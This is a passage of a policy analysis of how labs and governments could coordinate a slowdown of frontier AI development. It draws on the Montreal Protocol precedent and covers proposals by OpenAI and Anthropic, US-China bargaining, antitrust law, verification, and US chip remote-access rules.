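Staying out also became costly. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. By 1993 they had also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members, and most had banned imports of non-members' goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that never signed could still avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

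### Why the same terms would work less well for AI

Developing countries wanted refrigeration, which they could have without CFCs. A lab that wants to build the best AI has no such substitute, though a state that only wants to use AI could accept access to someone else's. The fund also paid mainly for new equipment and factory closures, whose costs experts could estimate. Compensation for giving up a chance of winning the AI race would cost far more, though nobody can reliably estimate the amount. One per cent of Anthropic's value at its share sale in November was $15 billion, roughly three times what the fund has approved in 35 years.

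Grace periods are riskier for AI than they were for CFCs. A small country that kept using CFCs for ten more years added a little to damage that built up over decades, but a lab that kept advancing for even a year might build the system everyone else had agreed not to build. For the same reason, an agreement covering two-thirds of the countries or labs involved could largely protect the ozone layer but might do much less to prevent an AI catastrophe.

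Air sampling can also detect cheating on CFCs. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries reported almost no production. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, and even with CFCs, the cheating lasted for years before anyone noticed.

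### Altman's forum

Sam Altman's proposed forum would use access to AI as a reward and denial of access as a penalty. In a July op-ed, he wrote that the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

These terms suit those outside the race, such as an American ally that trains no frontier models. The rules would put little burden on it, and it would get the technology it wants. The terms offer much less to a laggard like Moonshot, which is trying to replace the leaders' models rather than rent them.

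The global standards forum that Altman discussed with G7 leaders might not offer China a place. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane later described it as a space for "the different democratic countries" to work on standards. He hoped that meeting the standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models.

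The threat of losing access is also weaker than it sounds, because a country denied frontier models could wait about three months and download an open-weight model roughly as good as the ones it was denied. In cybersecurity, the wait would be more like six or seven months, which matters more to a country under attack from hackers. The threat would be stronger if the leaders pulled further ahead or if developers stopped releasing good open-weight models.

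Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues that AI standards need the kind of enforcement that financial rules have. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, risk being blacklisted in financial markets. National regulators enforce the Basel rules on how much capital banks must hold. But nearly every country needs foreign banks, and so far few need the newest AI model as badly.

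Altman also has a commercial reason to like the plan, because OpenAI sells the product that the forum would offer as a reward. A country with secure access to that product would have less reason to build its own.

As Altman described it in July, the forum would set standards but not the pace of AI development. Two days before he addressed the UN Security Council in September, OpenAI released proposals for international standards, including new ways to track the risks of misaligned AI (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). OpenAI has also said it wants an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. If the forum had that power, laggards would have much more to lose by joining.

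### OpenAI's capability limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman still wanted AI development to continue, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

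These limits are a conditional ceiling. A laggard should like the first limit, because it could keep advancing while the leaders waited. But if the leaders could prove that their safeguards were adequate and the laggard couldn't, the limit would stop only the laggard. Z.ai, with its weak safeguards, has reason to worry. Leaders could make the limits more attractive by sharing the monitoring methods a lab would need in order to go beyond them.

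The proposal relies on a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a loss of about 2.3.

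Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he published them because he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. However, if the scores show that rivals are nearly level, they could encourage labs to take more risks, as some of the race models predict.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it.

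First, loss measures a model only after pretraining. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Second, labs can easily manipulate it. Labs usually want good scores, but a lab near a limit would want its model to score badly. Third, a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

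The choice of measure could also decide who gains from a ceiling. Each lab has a commercial reason to prefer a measure on which its rivals are closer to the limit, so disagreements about the measure could be commercial as well as scientific. For example, a limit on loss would hurt a lab that relied on huge pretraining runs more than one that was especially good at reinforcement learning.

Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Without a payment or a penalty, the only labs to join would be those that already feared the danger enough to accept limits or expected to gain from them.

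### What an agreement between the United States and China could offer

The guardrails that Trump and Xi agreed on in November do not slow either country down, so neither side had to compensate the other. Amodei's plan would slow development, but it offers China little besides a lower risk of catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's requests to Congress include three chip bills: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. His plan is closer to slowing down without China's agreement than to offering terms China might accept.

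Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted a stricter agreement in late 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs and monitor large collections of chips. This would treat the two countries more equally, since neither could keep developing more powerful AI. But the US government would have to give up a race it expects to win, and China would have to trust that the agreement wasn't a way to keep it behind.

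The most obvious trade would be for the United States to ease its chip controls while both countries accepted a limit on the pace of development. China would get an immediate benefit as well as a lower risk later. But if the agreement collapsed, China would be left with more chips and a better chance of catching up. The same problem divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when each wanted the other to take the first risk.

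### Antitrust law

In the United States, labs that agreed among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a promise by competitors to delay better products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

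Safety is not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a professional association of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that judgement to Congress.

Paying trailing labs to slow down could also create antitrust problems. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a drug company may break antitrust law by paying a competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug. If a leading lab paid a laggard to stop training, the deal could look much the same. Payments from a government fund would carry less legal risk than a private deal.

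Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. It is therefore legally safer for labs to ask Congress for a speed limit than to agree on one among themselves. Each lab could also adopt the same limit separately, as Pachocki suggests. That is probably less risky than a contract, though courts can sometimes infer an agreement from companies' behavior.

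Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by granting an antitrust waiver. David Sacks opposes one, in keeping with his view that worried labs can slow down by themselves. He has reason to be cautious, because a broad waiver could let the leaders fix prices or divide up customers in the name of safety. But refusing any waiver makes it harder for labs to coordinate a slowdown, and they say they can't risk slowing down alone.

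A narrow waiver would answer much of this objection. It could cover only limits on training, expire after a year or two, and require government officials to attend every meeting. Laggards should also want the waiver to give every lab near the frontier a right to take part, so the leaders couldn't write the rules without them.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are easier to detect than many other kinds of research. Inspectors could count chips, check power use and compare both with a lab's records. A better training method that needed no extra chips would be harder to detect. Labs could therefore comply with a freeze on the size of training runs while still improving capabilities.

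Outside evaluators with access to a lab's code and experiments would notice more, but they could also learn its secrets. Labs in the same country might accept evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. Rival states would find this far harder, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

Leaders could reduce the temptation to cheat by paying laggards in installments. If a laggard needed $6 billion to join and received it all at once, it could take the money and race in secret. If it received $1 billion a year, a violation discovered after the first payment would cost it the remaining $5 billion. The laggard would also need protection, because the leaders could stop paying once it had fallen too far behind to threaten them.

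### Whether pressure makes a laggard join or harden

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 puts new pressure on China's labs. Earlier controls limited which chips companies could ship to China, but Chinese labs could still rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide chips for a data centre if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

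The limit, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, is low for a company that trains large models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of a similar design to train its V3 model in 2024. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that operates as one, so operators can't avoid it by spreading the work across linked sites.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A company that wants a rule softened has a reason to emphasise the harm, but if the forecast is right, the effect would be large. When Moonshot released its latest weights, they were 64 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. If no other lab released a better open-weight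 model, that lag would grow to about eight months after a six-month wait for the next release, and to about 14 months after a year.

Pressure of this kind could reduce the payment a laggard needs to accept a slowdown. If it halved the value of the laggard's chance of catching up, from $8 billion to $4 billion, the laggard would accept a freeze for $2 billion instead of $6 billion. Japan similarly accepted a smaller navy in 1922 because it expected to do worse in an open race.

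But pressure can also raise the price of getting a country to join. If Chinese officials saw the rule as proof that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back, they might expect a freeze to cut the risk by only one point, worth $400 million. They might also place more value on developing AI without depending on the United States. If that raised the value of staying in the race to $10 billion, China would need $9.6 billion to join the freeze. This reaction has some precedent in 2025, when Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to have.

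The rule also gives China no way to end the pressure by joining an agreement. It is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement does not mention a slowdown or offer to lift the restrictions in return for one. By contrast, China's trade with members of the Montreal Protocol depended on whether it met the treaty's terms.

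Trump and Xi agreed on their guardrails on the day the rule took effect, so the rule did not end their talks. It is too early to tell whether the rule made China more willing to slow down.

The United States could test this by granting licences to Chinese labs that accept outside testing and a limit on training. Rented computing power would work better for such a deal than exported chips, because the supplier could cut it off if a lab broke its promise.
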